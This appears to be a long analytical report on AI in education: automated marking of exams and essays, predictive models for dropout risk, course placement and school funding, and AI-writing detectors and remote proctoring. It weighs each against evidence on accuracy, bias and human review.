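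The pull also causes trouble when the AI only checks an examiner's marks. Suppose the university investigates differences of more than 5 marks, and the AI gives 69 to an essay that deserves 75. If the examiner correctly gives it 75, the university investigates. If she is too harsh and gives it 69, the marks match and nobody investigates. A 10-mark limit would avoid the false alarm but still wouldn't help the student whose essay was marked too harshly.

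Averaging the two marks reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The essay at 75 would get 72 and keep its First. An essay the examiner marked at 71 would get about 67 from the AI and average just under 69, losing its First.

In this example the university could stretch the AI's marks back out because the AI had ranked the essays perfectly. Real models rank essays less accurately. The OpRaise models scored from 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan to 0.65 at Cambridge on a measure of rank agreement where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Stretching their marks would restore some Firsts, but it would also enlarge the models' mistakes and give some of those Firsts to the wrong students.

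### Texas's hybrid scoring

Texas uses a trained program to score the written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. A redesign had increased the number of open-ended questions, which took people a long time to mark, six- or sevenfold. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. To build the program, the state collected 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds.

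In the Texas STAAR tests, a program first scores every answer written in English. People then score at least 25% of these answers, and their scores replace the program's (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023). People score all the answers in the Spanish tests.

Human scorers receive about 10% of answers at random. They also receive answers the program flags as unusual, for example because they contain words that weren't in its training examples, and answers where the program's confidence is in the lowest tenth. The scorers don't see the program's score, so that it doesn't influence theirs. An essay of fewer than nine words automatically gets zero without going to a human scorer.

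In spring 2024 the program alone determined the scores of about 7 million reading and writing answers, 72% of the total, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The program met the state's standards on every question in the random sample. It did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests it was sending the right ones to people. During marking, the state also retrained the program on fresh human scores and then rescored all the answers. This is a good way to deal with new questions, though it depends on having people who can mark quickly and well. The report describes the work of Cambium Assessment, the company that supplies the program, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

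School leaders were less satisfied. NBC DFW reported that 45% to 50% of Dallas students, depending on the grade, were getting zero on their written answers. These zeros alone don't prove the program was wrong, because the mark scheme can give zero to a genuine but disorganised attempt. The district later asked for people to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

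The Dallas results did not persuade a judge, who wrote that rescoring could show whether the program and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" His objection was reasonable, since two people would also disagree about some answers. Dallas may also have chosen the tests whose scores it thought most likely to rise. A fairer comparison would take one random sample of answers scored by the program and another of answers scored by people, have new scorers mark both without seeing the earlier scores, and compare how often the scores in each sample rose or fell.

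Rescoring also favours districts with the time and money to ask for it, because the district has to make the request and pays a fee unless the score changes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington made 4,370 requests. After the district appealed, the state raised the letter grades of six Arlington schools, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

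More Texas scores changed in 2026, but the automated scoring program doesn't seem to have been responsible. The Texas Tribune reports that experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them, or roughly 27,000. The changes were to the marking of answers that consisted of a number, word or short phrase. According to Texas Public Radio (2026), the education agency said the program hadn't graded any of these answers. Somebody still has to check that the list of accepted answers is complete, even if short answers may be easier to mark than essays.

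### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In 2025, automated scoring gave about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts's state tests the wrong preliminary scores. People had given about a tenth of the essays a second reading, but the problem was discovered after a teacher in Lowell read her students' work and thought the scores looked wrong. The state's testing contractor then rescored the affected essays.

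A random tenth would have included about 140 of the faulty scores. But the state tests produce hundreds of thousands of essays, so these would have been scattered among tens of thousands of others, many with ordinary disagreements between the program and the reader. A sample like this measures overall accuracy well but can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. The teacher had far fewer essays to check and knew what her students could do. Schools can provide this extra check only if they receive the essays with the scores, early enough to correct a mistake.

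### Teachers' approval in Singapore

Singapore's education ministry has developed a tool called Markly that drafts feedback on students' writing. According to The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, geography teachers can already use it, and some secondary schools are trying it in English, history and social studies. Teachers can edit or reject Markly's suggestions before students see them, and they remain responsible for the feedback they share.

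Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the trial, marks three to five essays himself so that Markly can imitate his style. His class was on its sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He said six rounds of marking would take nearly a whole term by hand but take three weeks with Markly. The tool can also give grades, but he has left that feature off because he wants students to concentrate on improving their work. He grades the final version without AI.

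This is a much safer use than marking a final exam. If Markly wrongly criticises an introduction and Ghazali misses it, the student can question the comment or ignore it in the next draft. But students may not be able to tell how much attention their teacher has paid, or even whether he read the essay before approving feedback written in his own style. When OpRaise gave staff and students human and AI feedback of the same length, they struggled to tell which was which.

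Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, worries that students would lose access to their teacher's expertise, which is one of the main things they came for. Ghazali's student Chloe Loh similarly said that the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, whereas Ghazali knows her weak spots and explains them in a way she understands.

### New Zealand and the loss of marking expertise

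New Zealand uses AI to mark the reading, writing and maths tests that students must pass to get the NCEA, its main school qualification. The country's qualifications authority reported "80+%" agreement between the AI and human markers, according to the Otago Daily Times's account of a paper from the Post Primary Teachers' Association, the secondary teachers' union. The number of people who check the marks has fallen from 100 in 2024 to 34.

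The agreement figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it isn't clear whether it refers to individual answers or to students' final results. If it refers to passing and failing, it could be high because most students passed. The fall in the number of checkers shows that the authority is relying more on the software, not that the software has become more accurate. Education minister Erica Stanford wants automated marking to be possible by 2028 even for assignments that teachers have traditionally marked. A good record on short tests wouldn't justify this because, as the union notes, AI does worse on complex work.

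Another of the union's objections would apply even if the AI were accurate. It argues that teachers learn from marking because they see how students respond to questions, where they go wrong and what the standard looks like in practice. In its words, "Marking is how the profession learns, maintains standards, and ensures fairness." Some of its members are enthusiastic about the time AI marking could save, but the union wants teachers to keep control, with AI assisting them.

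The union has an interest in protecting its members' work, but Williamson shares its concern about expertise. She doubts that training would fully replace what teachers learn as examiners, because schools might give it lower priority and its funding could disappear after the initial enthusiasm. Exam boards, by contrast, have to pay for marking because they need the marks.

The loss would be more serious if more teachers stopped marking, or if they stopped marking the scripts they learn most from. New Zealand has lost 66 checkers, which probably makes little difference to the profession as a whole. Replacing most of England's examiners would be a much bigger change. A chemistry teacher learns little from marking the answer "oxygen" for the five-hundredth time, but marking thirty essays on the same question could change how she teaches it.

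Reviewing AI marks may not preserve this expertise as well as marking does. A teacher who approves suggested marks doesn't have to apply the standard herself, as she would if she decided on a mark before seeing the AI's, and she may gradually lose the ability to tell when the suggestions are wrong. So if a board has teachers mark a sample every year to keep up their expertise, they should do it without seeing the AI's marks. The board could also use these new marks to test the software.

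The board would need those teachers if the software failed during the marking season, when the board has only a few weeks to produce results. Universities face a similar risk. OpRaise warns that once a university has moved staff and money away from marking, it may struggle to return to human marking, or even to collect enough good human marks to find out whether it should.

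## Predictions used for placement and progression

An adviser who doubts a prediction that a student will leave can't check it the way an examiner can check a machine's mark, by marking the essay herself. The prediction concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so the adviser can be certain only by waiting, and by then she may have lost the chance to help.

### How past students produce a label

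From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored pupils in the middle grades on their chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly a decade of its data and models in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. To score pupils who were in eighth grade (aged about 13) in 2020–21, the state trained a model on the records of pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because it knew whether they had graduated. It had more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race, family income, test scores and school size. The model gave each new pupil a score between 0 and 1, based on what had happened to similar pupils five to nine years earlier.

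Wisconsin set the cutoff for its dropout-risk scores at 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Scores below about 0.755 meant high risk, scores above about 0.815 meant low risk, and those in between meant moderate risk. Each year about 11% of pupils were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk. Officials had chosen the cutoff to balance the numbers in each group. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list twice a year with green, yellow or red beside each pupil's name. The colours didn't distinguish a pupil who scored 0.75 from one who scored 0.30.

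High school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first. But a red label might persuade one counsellor to arrange tutoring and another to keep the pupil out of advanced algebra. The second counsellor would probably never find out if the decision was wrong, because a pupil who doesn't take the course can't show that they would have passed it. Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee, told The Markup, the news site that carried out the investigation, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites another Markup investigation, which raised a similar concern that universities' models could steer minority students into "easier" majors.

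### Whether Wisconsin's labels helped

The system did sort pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of pupils with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a yellow label and just under 70% of those with a red one. Most pupils in even the highest-risk group therefore graduated on time. The green group was also so large that it included many of the pupils who didn't. These figures imply that roughly 70 of every 1,000 pupils failed to graduate on time, and that about 25 of those 70 had a green label. A counsellor who checked only the pupils with red and yellow labels would have missed more than a third of those who didn't graduate on time.

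To test whether the labels mattered, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just above or below a cutoff between labels. A pupil at 0.754 is much like one at 0.756, so if the first group graduates more often, the red label is probably the reason. Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all. The estimate for a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero. This method can't detect a benefit that reached red and yellow pupils equally, such as a counsellor taking more interest in everyone on the list.

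Nobody knows what schools did for the pupils with red labels. The state recommended looking at these pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what they did. Counsellors may have ignored the labels or offered help that didn't work. The paper also describes an earlier randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools in the Midwest. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages.

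The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. Each model picked the riskiest 11% of about 40,000 pupils who weren't in the training data. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model. So for every 1,000 pupils picked, the full model found about 70 more who wouldn't graduate on time.

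Perdomo and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters, because help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would do as much good in either group. This depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. School-level scores also miss struggling pupils in good schools, and every pupil in a school gets the same score, so a counsellor can't use them to choose among her own pupils. These limits would be a strong argument for individual scores if those worked well within a school, but among pupils in the same school environment, the available facts about individuals were only weakly related to who graduated.

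Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the students who left without a diploma. The state could pay for smaller classes at those schools without anyone having to review an individual student's score.

### Course placement at seven colleges

The best evidence for letting a model decide comes from American community colleges, which admit almost anyone who has finished high school. They usually give new students a placement test and put those who score below a cutoff into remedial classes, which cost money but don't count towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) compared the usual test with a simple model at seven colleges in New York State.

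In most cases the model combined the test score with high school grades and a few other facts, such as years since the student left school. It predicted the student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. The colleges' software couldn't run anything much more complicated than a weighted sum.

Faculty chose the cut-off from a table of projected results. In a hypothetical example for English, the old test put 40% of students in the college-level course, and 60% of those students passed. If the college instead admitted everyone with at least a 45% predicted chance of passing, it could put 75% of students in the course with the same pass rate. Faculty at the seven colleges chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates the same.

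Between 2016 and 2018 the researchers randomly assigned 12,526 new students to placement by the test or by the model. Neither the students nor their instructors knew which system had placed the students. The table shows the effect of the model in the first term.

| Effect of using the model | Mathematics | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students whose placement changed | 23% | 55% |
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
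| Enrolled in it | +2.6 points | +14 points |
| Passed it | +1.9 points | +7 points |

Students placed by the model attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits on average and passed about the same share of their college credits as the others. Part of the gain came from the new cut-offs, since admitting more students to a course gives more of them the chance to pass it. But the model was also better at identifying students who would pass. Students whom only the model would have admitted had a higher pass rate than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 10 percentage points in mathematics and 12 in English.

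This is good evidence that a model can place students better than a test score can. But the experiment did not compare the model with a human adviser or include a group whose placements an adviser reviewed, so it doesn't show whether review would have improved or worsened the results. If a college wanted advisers to review some placements, it could start with the students whom the model moved down, who made up about 8% of those placed in mathematics and 6% in English.

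Other faults in the model would be hard for an adviser to spot from a student's file. A college has results in the college-level course only for students whose scores on the old test let them take it, so the model has to estimate how everyone else would have done. At one college, the experiment let researchers measure the effect of these missing results, which nearly doubled the prediction error in English but made almost no difference in mathematics.

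The model also predicted whether a student would pass the college-level course, not whether she would benefit from a remedial class. The researchers estimated that only about 10% of students benefited from remedial mathematics and 6% from remedial English. An adviser could therefore be wrong to keep a student out of the college-level course even after confirming that she would probably fail it.

### Racial differences in the errors

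Models can reduce racial gaps in placement. At the same college, Bergman and colleagues compared Black and White students who were equally likely to pass college-level mathematics. The Black students were about 15 percentage points less likely than the White students to be placed in the course under the test, and 6 or 7 points less likely under the model. In English, the gap fell from 21 points to less than one.

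Predictions of who will finish a degree seem less encouraging. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) trained four common types of model on data from a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models predicted which of those who went to a four-year college would get a bachelor's degree, and they were correct about 77% of the time. The table shows one model's errors.

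| Error | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates for whom it predicted failure | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates for whom it predicted success | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

These errors harm different students depending on how a college uses the prediction. If it offers tutoring to the students it expects to fail, 65% of the White students who need help won't get an offer. If it steers those it expects to fail towards easier courses, the errors will mainly harm Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated.

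Gándara and colleagues tried four standard ways of correcting the bias. The most effective reduced the gaps considerably, but none removed them. Leaving race out of the data is also unlikely to be enough, since they cite a study of a large university where the gaps largely persisted whether or not the model used race. They built their models for research, so a college's own system may make different errors.

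In Wisconsin the bias seemed to run the other way. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached the White pupils sooner, although both groups were equally at risk. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023) warns of a similar problem at community colleges, where at-risk Black students could get less help than White students at lower risk.

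Both kinds of bias can exist in the same system. If Black students leave more often, their scores will tend to be lower, so more of those who would have stayed fall below the cutoff. But a Black student may still be more likely to leave than a White student with the same score. A college has to compare results for many students to detect either bias, because an adviser who reviews one student at a time is unlikely to notice it.

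### Nevada's at-risk pupils

Nevada used a prediction to distribute school funding. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program from the software company Infinite Campus uses about 70 facts about each pupil to calculate a "GRAD score", which estimates how likely the pupil is to graduate on time. Schools in several states use these scores to find pupils who need attention, according to Education Week (2024). In Nevada, pupils with scores in the lowest fifth count as at-risk, and in the 2025 fiscal year each of them brought their district an extra $3,294, or 35% of the basic amount per pupil. Pupils who already attract extra funding for a disability or for learning English don't also bring in the at-risk funding.

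The state had previously counted pupils as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. When it switched to the score, the number fell from 288,000 to about 63,000, as Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports. State law defines at-risk pupils as the neediest fifth, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, so a fifth would be classed as at risk even if every pupil's prospects improved or worsened. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model rated the other 225,000 pupils as safe.

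There was a reasonable case for the change. By 2023–24, 82% of all pupils in the state qualified for free or reduced-price meals, so the old measure did little to distinguish between pupils. The score identifies pupils who are behind. Of those it classified as at risk, 60% scored at the lowest level on the state's English tests, compared with 26% of other pupils.

But the results were unstable. Of the pupils who counted as at-risk in 2022–23, 47% no longer did a year later. Some had left the state's schools or moved into another funding category, but more than half dropped out of the count because their scores had changed. Washoe County's count fell by 1,833, or 36%, which would be worth about $6 million at the 2025 rate. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group, complains in its post *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that pupils who improve with the extra help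 then lose the funding for it.

It's hard to see where human review would fit in. A teacher may know that a pupil's family has just lost its home, but the state calculates the count from the records. Those records include how often a parent logs on to the school's website, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, and the weight given to each factor is secret. A parent who has no internet at home may look the same as one who has lost interest. A school could correct a mistake in the log, but without the weights it couldn't find out how much the mistake had affected the count.

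It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the cut-off. Nevada used Infinite Campus's percentiles, although a company representative told Education Week that Infinite Campus wasn't qualified to recommend where a state should set a funding cut-off.

### What advisers do with the scores

Wisconsin's data can't show whether staff added anything to the predictions. A randomised trial at Georgia State University provides better evidence. It assigned 520 students who entered in 2016 to specially trained advisers, who used computer alerts, regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and stepped in when something seemed wrong. Another 517 students had the university's standard advisers. After four years the first group had earned 6 more credits on average, and after six years its graduation rate was 7% higher. However, none of the ten other institutions in the trial found a significant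 benefit, so combining alerts with trained advisers does not reliably help students.

Schechtman and colleagues studied Georgia State advisers' notes on 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, the adviser recorded what she had done, such as telling the student to correct his timetable or see a careers counsellor. The researchers tested whether these actions were related to how students later did, after accounting for all the data available to an algorithm. If they were, the adviser had probably noticed something that wasn't in the data. By this test, about two-thirds of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on such knowledge. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money problems, personal circumstances and career plans.

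This supports the argument that people can find out facts a system lacks. But the researchers acknowledge that an action can pass the test without helping the student. They also didn't have the original risk scores, so they couldn't see how often advisers overruled them.

The advisers had time to learn these things. Three of them worked on the programme at any one time, each with about 170 students, and students had an average of about ten meetings each.

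Contacting students may also help. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a large randomised trial of students whom a model had given a 31–40% chance of completing. Those who received a motivational message or call were significantly more likely to stay. The trial tested the effect of the contact, not of having a person check the prediction first.

### The leavers nobody flagged

Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 first-year students will leave. A model flags 150 students, of whom 60 will leave and 90 will stay. It doesn't flag the other 40 leavers. The table shows what happens if advisers review the 150 flags, or if the university instead lowers the threshold so that the model flags 300 students.

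| Arrangement | Leavers flagged | Stayers flagged | Leavers not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Perfect reviewers | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Reviewers who clear 60 stayers and 10 leavers | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Lower threshold, no review | 80 | 220 | 20 |

Even perfect reviewers would miss the 40 leavers who were not flagged, because they review only flagged students. Real reviewers will also clear some students who go on to leave, so reviewing only the flags can increase the number of missed leavers but cannot reduce it. The reviewers might not notice the increase, because the share of flags that are correct rises from 40% to about 63%.

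If flagged students lose their place on an advanced module, perfect reviewers would save 90 students from an unjustified restriction. If flagged students are offered tutoring instead, the review matters mainly when tutoring is scarce. With only 60 tutoring places, a university that chose at random from the 150 flagged students would reach about 24 of the leavers, while perfect reviewers would let it reach all 60.

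No university could fill in this table with certainty. If tutoring persuades a flagged student to stay, she'll look like a false alarm at the end of the year, and a university that judged the model only by who left might conclude that the tutoring was unnecessary. To measure the errors properly, the university would have to withhold tutoring from some flagged students, which it could justify most easily if it didn't have enough tutoring places for everyone.

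The university could look for the 40 unflagged leavers in several ways. It could lower the threshold, but advisers would then have twice as many flags to handle. It could review a random 100 of the 850 unflagged students, but only about five of them would be leavers. Lecturers could refer students who worry them, and students could ask for help themselves. Regular meetings like those at Georgia State would also give advisers a chance to notice a student whose records look fine, but they take far more staff time than checking a list.

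## Suspected cheating: AI detectors and remote proctoring

A suspicion of cheating, unlike a prediction that a student will leave, concerns something that has already happened, so an investigator can look for evidence. The software that raised the suspicion may provide little of it. A proctoring system at least keeps a recording, but an AI detector mainly provides a score.

### How a text detector reaches its score

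A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in an essay is. If most words were easy to predict, the essay has low "perplexity" and looks more like machine writing. Some detectors also measure how much the predictability varies, or "burstiness". According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, the commercial detector GPTZero uses both measures. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers. Their developers train them on large collections of human and AI writing, and the classifiers learn whatever patterns best separate the two.

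Either method can produce a number between 0 and 1, and the detector flags essays above a threshold. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, instead reports the percentage of the essay that its tool attributes to AI, according to *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, a 2023 Australian Catholic University notice to staff. A score of 84% therefore doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the student cheated.

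A plagiarism checker shows the lecturer the source a student seems to have copied, so she can compare the two texts. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector can't cite such a source, so nobody can check its result in the same way.

Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the student may not have committed misconduct. Some institutions let students use AI to polish their English, and a detector's score can't show whether the student or the model did the thinking. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively.

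### How proctoring software raises flags

Remote proctoring software records students through their webcams and microphones while they take an exam. The EU's AI Act lists this use as high-risk. The software estimates which way a student is looking in each video frame. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes a system for the Duolingo English Test that plots these directions as points on a chart, so that a human proctor can see whether the test taker kept looking at the same spot away from the screen.

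Other systems automatically turn such measurements into flags. Inside Higher Ed, an American news site, lists leaving one's seat, not looking consistently at the screen and talking aloud as typical triggers. A student who looks away from the screen may be reading notes on the wall or just thinking.

Disabled students may have particular trouble with remote proctoring. In the interviews for *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), one student who leans towards the screen to see it better described trying not to during an exam because the movement caused flags. Students who stim (repeat movements or sounds) had similar worries. Seven participants said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their movements made it harder to concentrate, and reviewing the flags later cannot undo that harm.

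Proctoring software also misses cheating. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of the research, found little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring catches cheats. It cites a 2021 test in which the software flagged none of the six students who cheated.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 5% of the essays are machine-written, the detector flags 450 of those 500, plus 95 of the 9,500 that students wrote themselves. About 17% of the flagged students are innocent. The table shows how this share changes with the amount of cheating and the false positive rate.

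| Essays that are machine-written | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | 10% |

A university rarely knows which row applies to it. Machine-written work is common in some places. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that 56% of applicants to an American master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although the programme forbade it. In a group like that, most flags would probably be right, but someone would still need to clear the 50 innocent students in the third row.

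The risk to an honest student also grows with the number of essays she submits. If each of 30 essays has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, she has about a 26% chance of at least one. In practice, the errors probably cluster on students whose writing resembles a machine's. Fewer students would then receive a false flag, but some would receive several, and a disciplinary panel might mistake a second flag for confirmation of the first.

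### Current error rates

The best commercial detectors now seem to flag human writing very rarely. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, mostly fiction. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, and the passages were by well-known writers rather than students. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on a larger sample of scientific abstracts and found that it wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000.

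The admissions study probably tested the writing closest to student work. Isley and colleagues ran the detectors on applications from before ChatGPT, when virtually nobody could have used AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, counting only high-confidence "AI written" results, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Also counting "mixed" and less confident results raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay roughly tenfold, so a university's error rate depends heavily on which results it treats as suspicious.

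These detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly all the text that AI had written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author. Pangram missed 26.5% to 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. Karr and colleagues found that both of the commercial detectors they tested missed nearly all AI text that had been deliberately disguised. A student who openly uses AI to tidy her prose may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

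The best-known evidence of bias against second-language writers is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Detectors in that study misclassified more than half of a set of essays for the TOEFL English test, according to *BAID* (2025), a later study of detector bias. Turnitin, which has an obvious interest, objects that the study used only 91 essays, all under 150 words, and did not test Turnitin's own detector. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, were falsely flagged more often. The direction of any bias may depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, whereas Liang and colleagues had found the opposite in English.

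HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (July 2026) still argued that detectors disadvantage international students in Britain, but it relied largely on older studies. Its warning does apply to many free tools. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and a widely used detector based on the RoBERTa model wrongly flagged 93% of the manuscripts. A lecturer who tries a free detector may not know its false positive rate.

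There is less evidence about other groups. Chambers and Kelley found that a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by writers who were likely autistic and 1.5% of general posts. But the detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

None of these recent tests of commercial products included Turnitin. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported the company's own figure, now more than three years old, of a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which the detector attributes more than 20% of the text to AI.

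### ProctorU's unreviewed flags

ProctorU, an American proctoring company, used to sell a cheap package in which software recorded an exam and sent its flags straight to the instructor. It sold this on condition that instructors review the flags, but Inside Higher Ed reported that they weren't. In May 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring (ProctorU, 2021). Its data showed that institutions had reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions.

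ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where faculty had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions. Inside Higher Ed describes the same figure as the share of faculty members who analysed their results from Proctorio, a competing product. The two measures could differ a lot, because a few faculty members with large classes might receive most of the flags.

Lack of time probably explains much of this. ProctorU estimated that reviewing the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student. Review would often have helped, because a person can immediately dismiss a flag caused by a barking dog or a student rubbing her eyes.

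It isn't clear what happened to the students whose flags nobody reviewed. If instructors ignored the flags, neither innocent students nor cheats were punished. If instructors acted on the flags without watching the recordings, some students may have lost marks for something innocent, such as a dog. ProctorU gave no figures on how often this happened. The company had a commercial reason to promote human proctors, since the AI-only package was its cheapest. But the figures it did publish also reflected badly on a product it had been selling, which makes them somewhat more believable.

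### Allegations at the Australian Catholic University

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) sensibly told staff from the start, in 2023, not to use Turnitin's AI score as the sole evidence for an allegation. In August 2024 it added that its academic integrity team would dismiss any case without other signs of AI use.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, suggests that this often didn't happen. It cites one university's internal documents, which recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. But emails and documents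 that the ABC obtained indicated that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student with a score of 84% asked for more evidence, the university sent him his own essay without the highlighting.

The university's account and the ABC's might both be partly right, because the rule was easy to satisfy. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*, a page of staff guidance from February 2024, listed correct grammar, few typing errors and "bland expression" among possible signs of AI use. Much the same qualities may have led the detector to flag the essay. A lecturer could add "bland expression" to the score and submit a case that seemed to have two pieces of evidence but really had one. The list also included invented references, which the lecturer could check.

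Students could suffer even if the university eventually cleared them. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for a decision. In the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. Other students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence, and integrity officers asked some for their notes and internet search histories. The university says it no longer does this. It also admitted that investigations had sometimes taken too long and said it regretted the effect on some students.

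ACU switched off its AI detector on 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot (ACU, 2025). Curtin University announced that it would do the same from January 2026 (*Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool*, 2025). The University of Melbourne also has a rule that a detector's report isn't enough for an allegation, but its student magazine, Farrago, found that staff often didn't clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

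### Evidence other than the score

In the example where 1% of essays are machine-written, the detector flags 90 guilty students and 99 innocent ones. A reviewer who has only their scores has no new information to tell them apart. Whether she upholds every flag or a random half of them, about 52% of the students she finds against will be innocent. Upholding only the flags with the highest scores might help, but the university could get the same result by raising the detector's threshold.

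Having a person reread a flagged essay helps a little. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays without seeing a detector's result. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would correctly pick out the AI essay about 70% of the time. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. A reviewer who knows that the software flagged an essay may do worse, because the score can anchor her judgement. A second detector isn't a fully independent check, since Karr and colleagues found that Pangram's and GPTZero's scores tended to rise and fall together.

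Evidence helps if innocent students can usually provide it and guilty ones usually can't. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of innocent students can show convincing drafts, but only 10% of guilty ones can. Suppose also that, of those who can't, 90% of the innocent and 30% of the guilty can explain their essays well in an oral examination.

| Reviewer finds against | Guilty | Innocent | Share innocent |
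| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the detector flagged | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Those without convincing drafts | 81 | About 20 | 20% |
| Those who also do badly in the oral examination | About 57 | About 2 | 3% |

The last approach spares nearly all innocent students but lets about a third of the guilty ones go. This trade-off seems reasonable when the penalty could be expulsion.

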